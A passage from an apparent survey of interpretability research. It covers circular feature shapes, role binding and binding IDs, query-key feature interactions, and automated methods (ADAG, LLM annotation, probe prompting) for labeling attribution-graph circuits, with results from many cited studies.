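Researchers could score a description of a shape by testing its predictions. If the days lie on a circle in calendar order, Monday's activation should be closer to Tuesday's than to Thursday's. A scorer could use the description to rank all 21 pairs of days by distance, and a program could compare that ranking with the real distances. A description with the right days in the wrong order would score badly. Researchers could also steer the model along the temperature curve and check whether the description correctly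 predicts which words become likely at each step.

Such a score would need a control with a shuffled order, just as label scores need one with shuffled labels. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from five dimensions of the activation, so it has five adjustable weights per coordinate to match seven days and might fit even a wrong order fairly well. Their plots are better evidence for the order, because the circle appears there without anyone fitting one.

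### The case for directions

Many concepts may not need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found only a few clear circles among 1,000 groups of features, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed most of them. Apollo Research suspects the method missed most of them, since a circle in two dimensions is about the easiest shape to notice. Bhalla and colleagues chose nine concepts because they vary continuously, and even among these, five have a single range that doesn't loop back, including age and the formality of a text. One direction could preserve most of the order along such a curve if it isn't bent too far.

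A curve may also be made of directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a competing account of the month circle, based on work by Prieto and colleagues, who built a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and propose that models build their representations from a fixed set of directions. Their theory predicts that many features in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. They haven't yet tested the residual streams of language models, where most labeling work is done.

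Peng and colleagues also show that correlated firing is enough to produce a manifold, even if the features' directions are unrelated. Suppose one feature fires most strongly for dates in mid-March and another for dates in mid-April. As the date moves from March to April, the first feature weakens and the second strengthens, so their sum traces a path between the two directions. A chain of such features traces a longer curve. In their experiments, small sets of features reproduced the shapes for dates and colors.

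If this is right, labels for single features could correctly describe what the model uses. The shape would depend on which features fire together and how strongly, which a list of labels doesn't include. A researcher could add a table of correlations to the list, but Apollo Research is unsure whether a large table would count as understanding.

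## Relations and the binding of features to roles

Even a complete list of the features active in a text, with their strengths, can fail to capture what the text means. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a scene in which one of two animals, a duck and a capybara, sits on the other. If a network represents the scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, the sum is the same whichever animal is on top. The labels "duck" and "capybara" would be correct either way, but they would not show which animal is on top.

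Binding means representing which property or role belongs to which thing. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the same difficulty with properties. The features "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" fit a red apple with a green pear and a green apple with a red pear equally well. Language models usually answer questions about such sentences correctly, so they must represent the difference somehow. Whether a label for a single feature can describe that difference depends on how the model represents it.

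### A direction for each role

One possibility is additive binding. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector for the animal on top and $\mathbf{y}$ the vector for the animal below. The network transforms each with its own fixed matrix before adding them:

$$\mathbf{r}=A\mathbf{x}+B\mathbf{y}.$$

Suppose "duck" is $(1,0)$ and "capybara" is $(0,1)$. Let the matrix $A$ map the top animal's vector to the first two of four coordinates, and let $B$ map the bottom animal's vector to the last two. A duck on a capybara is then $(1,0,0,1)$, and a capybara on a duck is $(0,1,1,0)$. Without the matrices, adding the two vectors would give $(1,1)$ for both scenes.

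A real network wouldn't need to reserve separate coordinates for each role. In a high-dimensional space, two random rotations $A$ and $B$ send the same vector to nearly orthogonal directions. The roles can therefore share dimensions in superposition, although doubling the number of directions increases interference.

If an SAE trains on scenes with many different animals in all combinations, Wattenberg and Viégas expect it to find two directions for ducks, $(1,0,0,0)$ for a duck on top and $(0,0,1,0)$ for a duck below. They call such duplicates echo features. An explainer would see examples about ducks for both features and could easily label both "duck", which would be another source of shared labels.

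Echo features should be related by a single matrix that turns every "on top" feature into its "below" counterpart. In the example, this matrix swaps the first two coordinates with the last two. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for this pattern in real dictionaries. If a single linear transformation paired up many features, that would be strong evidence for echo features and would also help organize the dictionary.

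But a large dictionary might learn whole scenes instead, such as "duck on a capybara", for the same reason that it may learn "blue square" rather than "blue" and "square". The label could then state the relation directly. However, ten animals need 20 role features but 90 scene features, and a thousand animals need 2,000 role features but 999,000 scene features. Most of these combinations would be too rare for the SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas make a similar point about "inspiring architecture", whose two parts may each be common enough to get a feature while the combination is not.

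### Detecting a concept and steering with it

If a concept has several echo features, the best direction for detecting it may not be the best one for steering. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's vector:

$$\mathbf{t}'_i=\mathbf{t}_i+A\,\mathbf{t}_{i-1}.$$

Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the direction for toxic content. If an insult comes just before the word "of", the vector for "of" contains $A\mathbf{v}$ but not $\mathbf{v}$. A classifier trained on tokens like "of" would learn to detect $A\mathbf{v}$ and could be very accurate.

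Subtracting $A\mathbf{v}$ from every token to make the model less toxic would do little if the model's next word depends mainly on what it represents about the current token, which lies along $\mathbf{v}$. The best intervention would probably subtract some amount of both directions, with the amounts determined by experiment. The label "toxic content" would fit both features without showing how much each one matters.

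Wattenberg and Viégas, who describe their arguments as conjectural and often based on idealized settings, cite several reports in which the best direction for prediction differed from the best one for steering. Echo features could cause this difference, but so could a classifier picking up a correlation that the model doesn't use.

### Looking for role features

Several studies have looked for features tied to roles, mostly with narrow sets of sentences. In one popular test, GPT-2 small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and has to complete it. The model answers "Mary", so it has to distinguish the recipient from the giver.

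In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 features on 2,000 prompts of this kind, using the activation at the last token. Each of the 16 names had at least one feature that fired strongly when the name was the recipient (30 to 52 on average) and weakly when it was the giver (0 to 7). "Mary, as the recipient" would be a reasonable label for such a feature. But the recipient's name is also the word the model is about to produce, so "the next word is Mary" fits just as well. Testing which label is right would require prompts in which Mary receives the book but some other word comes next.

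The model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with 15 of these features switched off at once, so it has other ways to find the answer. Munigety also compared how selective ten features were with how much removing each one affected the model's answer. The feature for "Sid" fired 321 times as strongly for the recipient as for the giver, yet removing it lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" fired 19 times as strongly for the recipient, and removing it lowered the preference by 1.16 logits. Across all ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. This looks like the gap between detection and steering, but ten features from one small SAE are weak evidence, and the selectivity ratio can be huge just because a feature barely fires for the giver.

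An SAE trained only on these prompts may also find roles more easily than one trained on ordinary text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared both kinds on the same task with a supervised dictionary built from the known recipient, giver and order of the names in each prompt. The supervised dictionary worked well for editing what the model represented about each role, which is good evidence that the model has usable directions for roles. Both kinds of SAE had interpretable features for the task but were worse for editing, and the SAEs trained on ordinary text needed more features for each edit.

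Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE trained on the task may learn only the stronger of two relevant attributes, even if it is only slightly stronger. If the missing attribute is a role, no feature represents it, so the pipeline cannot label it.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested newer models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They trained SAEs on the activations at the final full stop and matched each feature to the word and role it tracked best, such as "actor, as the subject". In three language models, a feature activated more strongly on a sentence with its word and role than on a sentence without them 94% to 98% of the time, where chance is 50%.

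Unfortunately, this score hardly tests the role. Take a feature that fires equally on "actor" as subject and as object, and score it as "actor, as the subject". Only one in 77 of the other sentences has "actor" as its object, and each of those counts as half a success because the feature fires equally strongly. The score is

$$1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{77}\approx 0.994,$$

which is higher than any of the three SAEs achieved. Sentences with the two roles swapped would have been much better negatives.

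The activations do distinguish the subject from the object. Simple linear classifiers trained on Qwen3-8B's activations identified both correctly over 99.8% of the time. Accuracy would have been about 50% if the activations had encoded only which two people were mentioned, without their order. However, the subject always comes first in these sentences, so the classifiers may have detected who was mentioned first rather than a grammatical role.

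Zhang and McCoy also fitted the activations with a formula that gives each role its own matrix, as in additive binding. On new sentences, it accounted for 64% to 74% of the variance in the three language models' activations. This supports the idea that the parts add up, but it doesn't show that one transformation links all the echo features. The formula gives each word 256 adjustable numbers, which is enough for 77 words to have unrelated directions in each role. The formula still worked in an exploratory test on word-role combinations left out of its training, which is more encouraging.

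Neurons can be selective for roles too. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found such neurons in models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters. Switching off the neurons for the agent (the one who acts) made the smaller models worse but improved the larger ones. So neurons with the same label, "agent", could have opposite effects in different models.

### Binding by reference

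Role features can describe one scene, but they can be ambiguous when one vector has to hold two. Suppose a duck sits on a capybara and a goose sits on a frog. The active features are "duck on top", "goose on top", "capybara below" and "frog below". The same four would be active if the duck sat on the frog and the goose sat on the capybara.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models deal with this when the information is spread over several tokens. In their main example, the text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model adds a binding ID vector to each name and each country:

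$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Alice}&=\mathbf{e}_{\text{Alice}}+\mathbf{m}_1, & \text{France}&=\mathbf{a}_{\text{France}}+\mathbf{n}_1,\\
\text{Bob}&=\mathbf{e}_{\text{Bob}}+\mathbf{m}_2, & \text{Thailand}&=\mathbf{a}_{\text{Thailand}}+\mathbf{n}_2.
\end{aligned}$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's. The ID works like a shared number that links two records in a database, and it contains no information about Bob or Thailand.

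If this is right, swapping only the ID vectors of the two countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the IDs by averaging over 500 samples, then swapped the IDs in LLaMA 30B. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

| IDs swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
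| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| those of the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| those of the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets restored the original matches, as expected. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Moving the names or countries within the text also changed little, so the model wasn't pairing them by position alone.

The IDs also worked across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, the task's own IDs gave an accuracy of 0.88, IDs from a task about fruit gave 0.80, IDs from a task about colored shapes gave 0.71, and random vectors gave 0.31, about the same as guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, although one question-answering task used a different one.

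This is much stronger evidence than there is for echo features, and it's a problem for a list of labels. The swap reverses the model's answers but leaves the parts that represent Alice, Bob, France and Thailand unchanged, so the labels for those parts would still be correct.

Wattenberg and Viégas worry that an SAE may not find the IDs. The vectors only have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them, so they could in principle be random from one text to the next. Feng and Steinhardt's results make complete randomness unlikely, because averaging random IDs over many texts would have cancelled them out. Their IDs seem to follow the order in which the pairs appear. An explainer might label one of them "second item introduced", which would be true of Bob, Thailand and many other things. A reader who knew that the model matches items by position could then work out where Bob lives,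 but neither item's label includes that rule.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) later tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position in the list worked well near the beginning and end of the context but became unreliable in the middle. Models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word paired with it, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. Ordinary content labels may be more helpful for the lexical mechanism, since a label can name the paired word.

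### Attention depends on pairs

Matching one token with another is the job of attention. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens, and higher scores make the later token take more information from the earlier one. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation of the token that is looking for information and $\mathbf{y}$ is that of the token it may look at, the score before normalization is

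$$s=\mathbf{x}^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{y}\approx\sum_{i,j} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,f_j(\mathbf{y})\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j\big),$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. The approximation replaces both activations with sums of SAE features, leaving out the constant vector and the reconstruction error. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on each token. The number in brackets can be positive for one partner and negative for another, so a feature has no fixed effect on attention that its label could state.

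In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this sum to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wanted to explain attention patterns, which earlier attribution graphs had treated as given when tracing the features behind one output. When the model completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the earlier graph showed only that "Sally" came from the first "Sally", not why the model attended to that word.

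The sum showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for "name of aunt or uncle" from "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common names for aunts.

The clearest case for relations is a yes-or-no question, "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answered yes, but it answered no when "yellow" was replaced with "red". A feature for plausible properties was active for yellow, and a feature for discordant statements was active for red. Both received much of their input from the "banana" token. The input features differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite results, so even accurate labels for those input features would not have helped much.

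The difference was in the heads that carried the information. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the scores of one set of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, and lowered those of another set, the discordance heads. Pairing "red" with "banana" did the opposite. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

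The method still needs labels, because a pair of features is understandable only if someone knows what both represent. It also explains attention scores better than attention itself, since the attention a token receives depends on the other tokens' scores too, and may be high only because those are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect these competing scores but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They left the binding of entities to future work.

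Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, did look at binding, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They don't start from a dictionary. They compare pairs of tokens that match in some chosen respect with pairs that don't, keep everything else the same, and compute

$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mid\text{match}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\big],$$

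where $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{k}$ are the query and key vectors. The main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head stores the matching information. On an artificial task, changing the keys along these directions moved all the attention from one token to another. In the two language models, they report finding such directions for binding as well as for categories of words. A researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as a match, however, so the method can locate a known relation but won't propose an unknown one.

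A head's attention can also reflect a role directly. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) found that verbs in one head of BERT attended more to the one who acts than to the one acted on, whatever the sentence's syntax. A description of that head has to mention both the verb and the word it attends to.

### What a better label could fix

If models use additive binding, labels that include the role would solve much of the problem. "Duck, as the one on top" and "capybara, as the one below" together describe the scene completely. An explainer could write such labels from the usual examples, since the role is normally visible in the text, but a test with random negatives doesn't reward it for including the role. Adding sentences with swapped roles as hard negatives would improve the test, and these sentences are easy to generate.

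None of the searches for role features described above used an explainer to label what it found, so it is still a guess that labeling pipelines leave the role out of their labels. The searches also did not show that echo features are common in a large SAE trained on ordinary text.

Longer labels wouldn't help with binding IDs or attention. If a text says "Bob lives in Thailand", a binding ID links the tokens "Bob" and "Thailand", but the same ID will link a different pair in the next text. For attention, a complete label for a "banana" feature would have to list the features it pairs with in every head. A dictionary of 16,000 features has 256 million ordered pairs per head, although most of them probably matter very little.

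Some researchers have therefore begun to describe pairs of features. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) expresses an attention head's computation as rules, for example that an output becomes more likely when one feature appears earlier in the text and another appears at the current token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for inspecting attention heads.

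*PolySAE* (2026) keeps ordinary features but lets the decoder multiply their strengths together, so it can represent combinations such as "Black" with "Americans". This helps with meanings that depend on several features at one token. But it can't distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck if both scenes activate the same features equally, because the products would also be equal.

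Wattenberg and Viégas propose training an SAE on the differences between token vectors. Earlier work on BERT found that such differences reflect how words are connected in a sentence, so some of the resulting features might represent relations, such as an adjective modifying a noun. A short label could name such a relation, but it would apply to a pair of tokens rather than a single token.

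## Labeling circuits instead of single features

A pair of features can describe one interaction inside a model, but many answers depend on several interactions in sequence. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first derive "Texas" from "Dallas" and then "Austin" from "Texas". If a feature labeled "Texas" is active on this prompt, the label is equally accurate whether the feature is the step that leads to "Austin" or is active only because texts about Dallas tend to mention Texas.

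Researchers trace the circuit behind a model's answer, meaning the features that contributed to the answer and the links between them. The circuit for even a short prompt can contain hundreds of features, which creates a new labeling problem.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* how to build an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt led to one output token. They first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens and the most likely outputs. It also has uninterpretable error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

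The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much each unit of that activation adds to the input of $t$. The weights of all the links into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it fires.

The sum is exact only because the method freezes the model's attention patterns and normalization at their values on the prompt. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it, which Kamath and colleagues later added.

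The graph for a short prompt can contain millions of links. Pruning the less influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behavior it explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links can still remain.

### Grouping by hand

In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They read the examples for each feature in the Dallas graph and sorted the features into groups called supernodes. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". "Say" marks features that promote a particular output.

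These links are claims about the model, and Lindsey and colleagues tested them after choosing the groups. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the "Texas" features represent the U.S. state that the model uses, although the graph also contains a shortcut that skips the two steps.

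How features are grouped depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model turns "The National Digital Analytics Group" into an acronym, and found three features for the word "digital" in different contexts and capitalizations. Careful labels for the three features would include those differences, but only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one group even includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on the player's name, because it also responds to the name.

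They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar output directions or similar links, but no method covered all the kinds of group they needed. They also found human-written labels more reliable than those from their automated pipeline. The work is therefore slow, and Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a researcher needs one to two hours per graph. Even with that effort, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

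### Grouping by cause and effect

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process, from tracing a circuit to labeling its groups of features. Their method can use any kind of feature, but they applied it to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The first step finds the neurons that matter. For a neuron with activation $m$, the attribution score is

$$\alpha=m\,\frac{\partial\,\text{target}}{\partial m},$$

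where the target is the sum of the logits of the five most likely next tokens. Multiplying the derivative by $m$ turns a sensitivity into an estimate of how much the neuron contributed. ADAG keeps neurons whose score is above 0.5% of the target. To get cleaner estimates, it calculates derivatives as if the model's nonlinear parts were fixed multipliers, and it ignores effects on where attention looks.

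Next, ADAG describes each remaining neuron with two lists of numbers. The input profile estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron, and the output profile estimates how much the neuron contributed to each candidate next token:

$$\text{in}_i=\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i},\qquad \text{out}_j=m\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ in the prompt, and $\ell_j$ is the logit of candidate $j$. On the Dallas prompt, a neuron for the state might have a large input value for "Dallas" and a large output value for "Austin".

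To decide which neurons belong together, ADAG compares their profiles. Let $A$ be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input profiles and $C$ that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the neurons on one prompt is the harmonic mean

$$S=\frac{2AC}{A+C},$$

and the final value is an average over all the prompts in which both neurons appear. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, an ordinary average would give 0.5, but the harmonic mean gives only 0.18. If their outputs are opposed, it gives 0. This keeps a neuron that promotes "Austin" apart from one that suppresses it, even when the same words activate both.

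ADAG then applies spectral clustering. This treats the similarities as the strengths of connections in a network and gives each neuron new coordinates, so that strongly connected neurons lie close together. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2},$$

where $S$ is now the table of all pairwise similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to the others. An ordinary clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the neurons by their new coordinates into a number of groups that the researchers choose by hand.

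With 64 groups on a set of questions about state capitals, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had completely opposed effects, compared with about 10% of pairs when k-means clustered the raw profiles instead. But the groups weren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are compact and far apart, was only 0.19.

To label each group, ADAG first averages the profiles within it. One explainer describes the group from the prompts with the important input tokens marked, and another describes it from the prompts with the group's effect on each candidate output. A scorer then predicts the same numbers from each description, as in simulation scoring, and the pipeline keeps the input description and the output description whose predictions correlate best with the actual numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 turns these two descriptions into a label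 of one to three words. Unlike the explainers in single-feature pipelines, it gets the descriptions of all the groups at once and is instructed to make their labels distinct where possible.

### What nearby tokens leave out

Input and output profiles are worth computing only if they contain something that ordinary examples don't. Arora and colleagues tested this with 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama. They traced each neuron's 20 strongest activations back to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of what made neurons fire in the first three layers, but not in later layers, where an increasing share came from further back.

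A standard prompt marks the token on which a neuron fires, but the word that caused the firing may be much earlier in the text and unmarked. Paulo and colleagues use 32-token windows, so the explainer may still identify that word, but the prompt doesn't indicate which earlier words matter.

A neuron can also affect predictions later in the text, especially if it is in an early layer. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position.

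These measurements leave out the start-of-text token, which received most of the attribution in later layers but carries little information about content. Arora and colleagues measured neurons, not SAE features, which might depend less on distant text.

### How good are the descriptions?

In an earlier study, the same team had sorted the neurons behind the Dallas answer into eight groups by hand. Arora and colleagues used these groups to test the labeling step separately from the clustering. An expert and the language models described the same groups from the same examples, and the same scorers graded both sets of descriptions. The table shows some of the correlations.

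| Group | Input, expert | Input, model | Output, expert | Output, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The models matched the expert on inputs and did clearly better on outputs. But a model's score is the best of 20 attempts, and the scorer that picks the best attempt also grades it. The scoring also uses prompts the explainer has already read, so it doesn't test whether a description applies to new text.

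When ADAG did the grouping itself, it divided the neurons for the whole set of questions into 64 groups. Arora and colleagues then switched off each group in turn on the Dallas prompt.

| Group switched off | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| none | Austin 96.5% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "capital city initiation" | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
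| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4% |

Most of these changes fit the labels. Without the first group, the model names the state instead of its capital. Without "Dallas Texas", it starts to name other capitals ("Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City"), much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its "Dallas" features. The last label means that the group suppresses southern capitals, and removing the group makes Austin slightly more likely.

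However, the labels "capital city first token" and "capital city initiation" mean nearly the same thing, but only the first group changes the answer when removed, so a reader couldn't tell from the labels alone which group matters. The pattern also doesn't hold equally well for other cities. Switching off "Los Angeles California" on the corresponding prompt left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, so either other groups also carry the state or the model has another route to the answer.

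The short labels also hide some poor descriptions. The input description behind "Dallas Texas" lists "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" as examples alongside Dallas. The paper's appendix has two lists of short labels for what seem to be the same groups, and one group is labeled "small state names" in the first list and "Delaware Wyoming" in the second.

ADAG can still be useful. Arora and colleagues also used it to find groups of neurons that make a known jailbreak more or less likely to work.

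### Grouping ordinary labels

Patel and colleagues use a much simpler method. They write a label for each feature in the graph and have a language model sort the labels into groups. If this works, labels for single features may contain most of what is needed to understand a circuit, and the main remaining task may be to combine them.

They used Gemma 2 2B with an ordinary transcoder for each layer, and GPT-5 mini for all the language-model steps. The explainer writes each label from five activating examples and lists of the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. A model then reads the labels of the 50 most influential features and proposes supernodes. It assigns the remaining features to these in batches of 50, leaving out any that seem irrelevant, and a last pass merges, renames or drops groups. The instructions call for separate "Austin" and "say Austin" groups and discourage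 groups for grammar and punctuation.

The labels differ slightly from those in a public database because the explainer also receives the prompt that the graph is about. Its instructions allow it to use the prompt to resolve ambiguity but not as evidence in itself. Without the prompt, the labels would probably be somewhat harder to group.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. For 97 of them, it produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". For two others, the relevant features were in the graph but the method didn't group them, and for the last, the pruned graph contained none. Switching off the supernode made the right answer less likely and doubling its activity made it more likely, including on questions that the model got wrong. Each graph had 40 to 80 features and cost about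 5 cents to annotate, while denser graphs of about 585 features cost about 60 cents each.

This is the best evidence that labels for single features are good enough as raw material for labeling circuits. For a question with one clear intermediate step, nobody had to compute new profiles or examine the links, and a model did the work for a few cents, when it had taken a person an hour or more.

Such low costs also make it possible to search for circuits that nobody has thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 sentence openings from Wikipedia, and a stronger model picked ten for them to read. They found two interesting. One was for the opening "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continues with "Fork". Several supernodes in the graph concern rivers, although the text doesn't mention water. When they let the model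 keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river.

The method depends on features that are easy to label. On the same 100 questions, it placed 60% of transcoder features in supernodes but only 22% of MLP neurons. For a question about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a supernode for Vermont, but the neuron graph did not. ADAG has an advantage because it can group neurons by what they do on the prompts before anyone describes them.

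Patel and colleagues call their grouping naive. It ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt, and the links in the graph, which people use to trace a circuit back from the answer. Patel and colleagues also studied only one small model. A question about a state capital is an easy case, because the intermediate step has a name that appears in plain text and therefore in the labels.

### Arithmetic

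Addition is harder because its intermediate steps are seldom written down. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path works out the last digit of the sum from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate its size, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98. This keeps the right tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. (The pattern isn't perfect, since suppressing the 9 gave 91 and not 92.)

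Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions to see whether its supernodes would show anything similar. In their two example graphs, for 114 + 405 and 60 + 90, the supernodes had names such as "year digits", "digits and currency" and "plus as 'at least'". A language model sorted all 1,885 supernode names by type. About 65% referred to tokens in the prompt, 29% were some version of "say a number", and 12 names, under 1%, described a step in the arithmetic.

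The failure may have a cause other than the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues could recognize arithmetic features because they plotted each one's activity over all two-digit additions, where a feature for the last digit of a sum shows up as clear stripes. In five snippets of ordinary text, the same feature might well look like one for years or prices. Gemma also writes numbers one digit at a time. For 114 + 405, it only had to produce the 5 at the start of 519, so it may not use the same steps as Claude at that point.

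ADAG found arithmetic groups when Arora and colleagues ran it on all 10,000 two-digit additions with Llama. Its labels for 18 + 24 include "sums near 42" and "correct even sums". Its evidence consisted entirely of sums, which supports the idea that the examples matter more than the grouping.

Even so, the labels are imperfect. The "sums near 42" group is also active when the sum is about 140, and four groups share the label "not[correct sums]". When Arora and colleagues switched off or doubled each group in turn, the model still answered 42 every time. The probability of 42 was 93.8% with "sums near 42" switched off and 89.1% with it doubled, the reverse of the effect expected from the label. The differences are small, and a computation with parallel paths may still reach the right answer without any one group. But labeling each group separately doesn't explain how the groups together produce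 42 from 18 + 24.

### Probe prompting

For a third method, described in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) have a language model write four or five short variations on the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". They record where each feature in the graph fires on these probes, then use fixed rules to give it a role and a name. If a feature's strongest activation falls on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, and it has no other peak, the rules label it as representing that word. If it peaks on small words like "is" and "the" and comes from layer 7 or later, they label it a "say" feature and name it after a nearby content word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

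One feature in the Dallas graph fires weakly on "is" and looks like a feature for that word. On the probes, it also fires on "the" and "as", most strongly on the "the" just before "capital", so the rules name it "Say (capital)". It fires on the "is" before "Austin" as well, which suggests that "say a capital city" would be a better label. The rules can't produce that label because they take labels from the words in the probes.

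For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes. About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through these features, compared with 30% for a version on Neuronpedia that people grouped by hand. The manual version has only 21 features, so it is much easier to read.

Birardi and Paulo test their groups by swapping one entity for another, as Lindsey's team did with Texas and California. They suppress the groups for one state, amplify those for another, and check whether the model names the second state's capital. With Texas as the target, swaps from the other 49 states worked 40 times with the automatic groups for Texas and 38 times with the human ones. Using the same number of random features from the same layers never worked. Using the most influential features, whatever they represent, worked at most six times.

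The same test worked for 73% of all pairs of states and 78% of pairs of characters from books, where the model had to name the author. It worked for 42% of pairs of products and their founders, and only 19% of pairs of paintings and the first names of their painters. These figures are generous because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each pair and counted a success if any of them worked. When they used all three groups for each state at a standard strength, the test worked for about 31% of pairs of states. Random controls succeeded in only 0% to 8% of pairs, even though the researchers also searched over strengths for these and counted the best of three random draws.

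A failed swap can show where a label is wrong. In one swap from Windows to Oculus, Birardi and Paulo amplified the group meant to represent the company, hoping that the model would name its founder, Palmer Luckey. The model instead produced "Rift", the name of the company's headset, so they hypothesize that the group represented the product. They tuned the rules on a few pilot circuits and did not test how sensitive the results are to the thresholds. The English rules failed on a French prompt.

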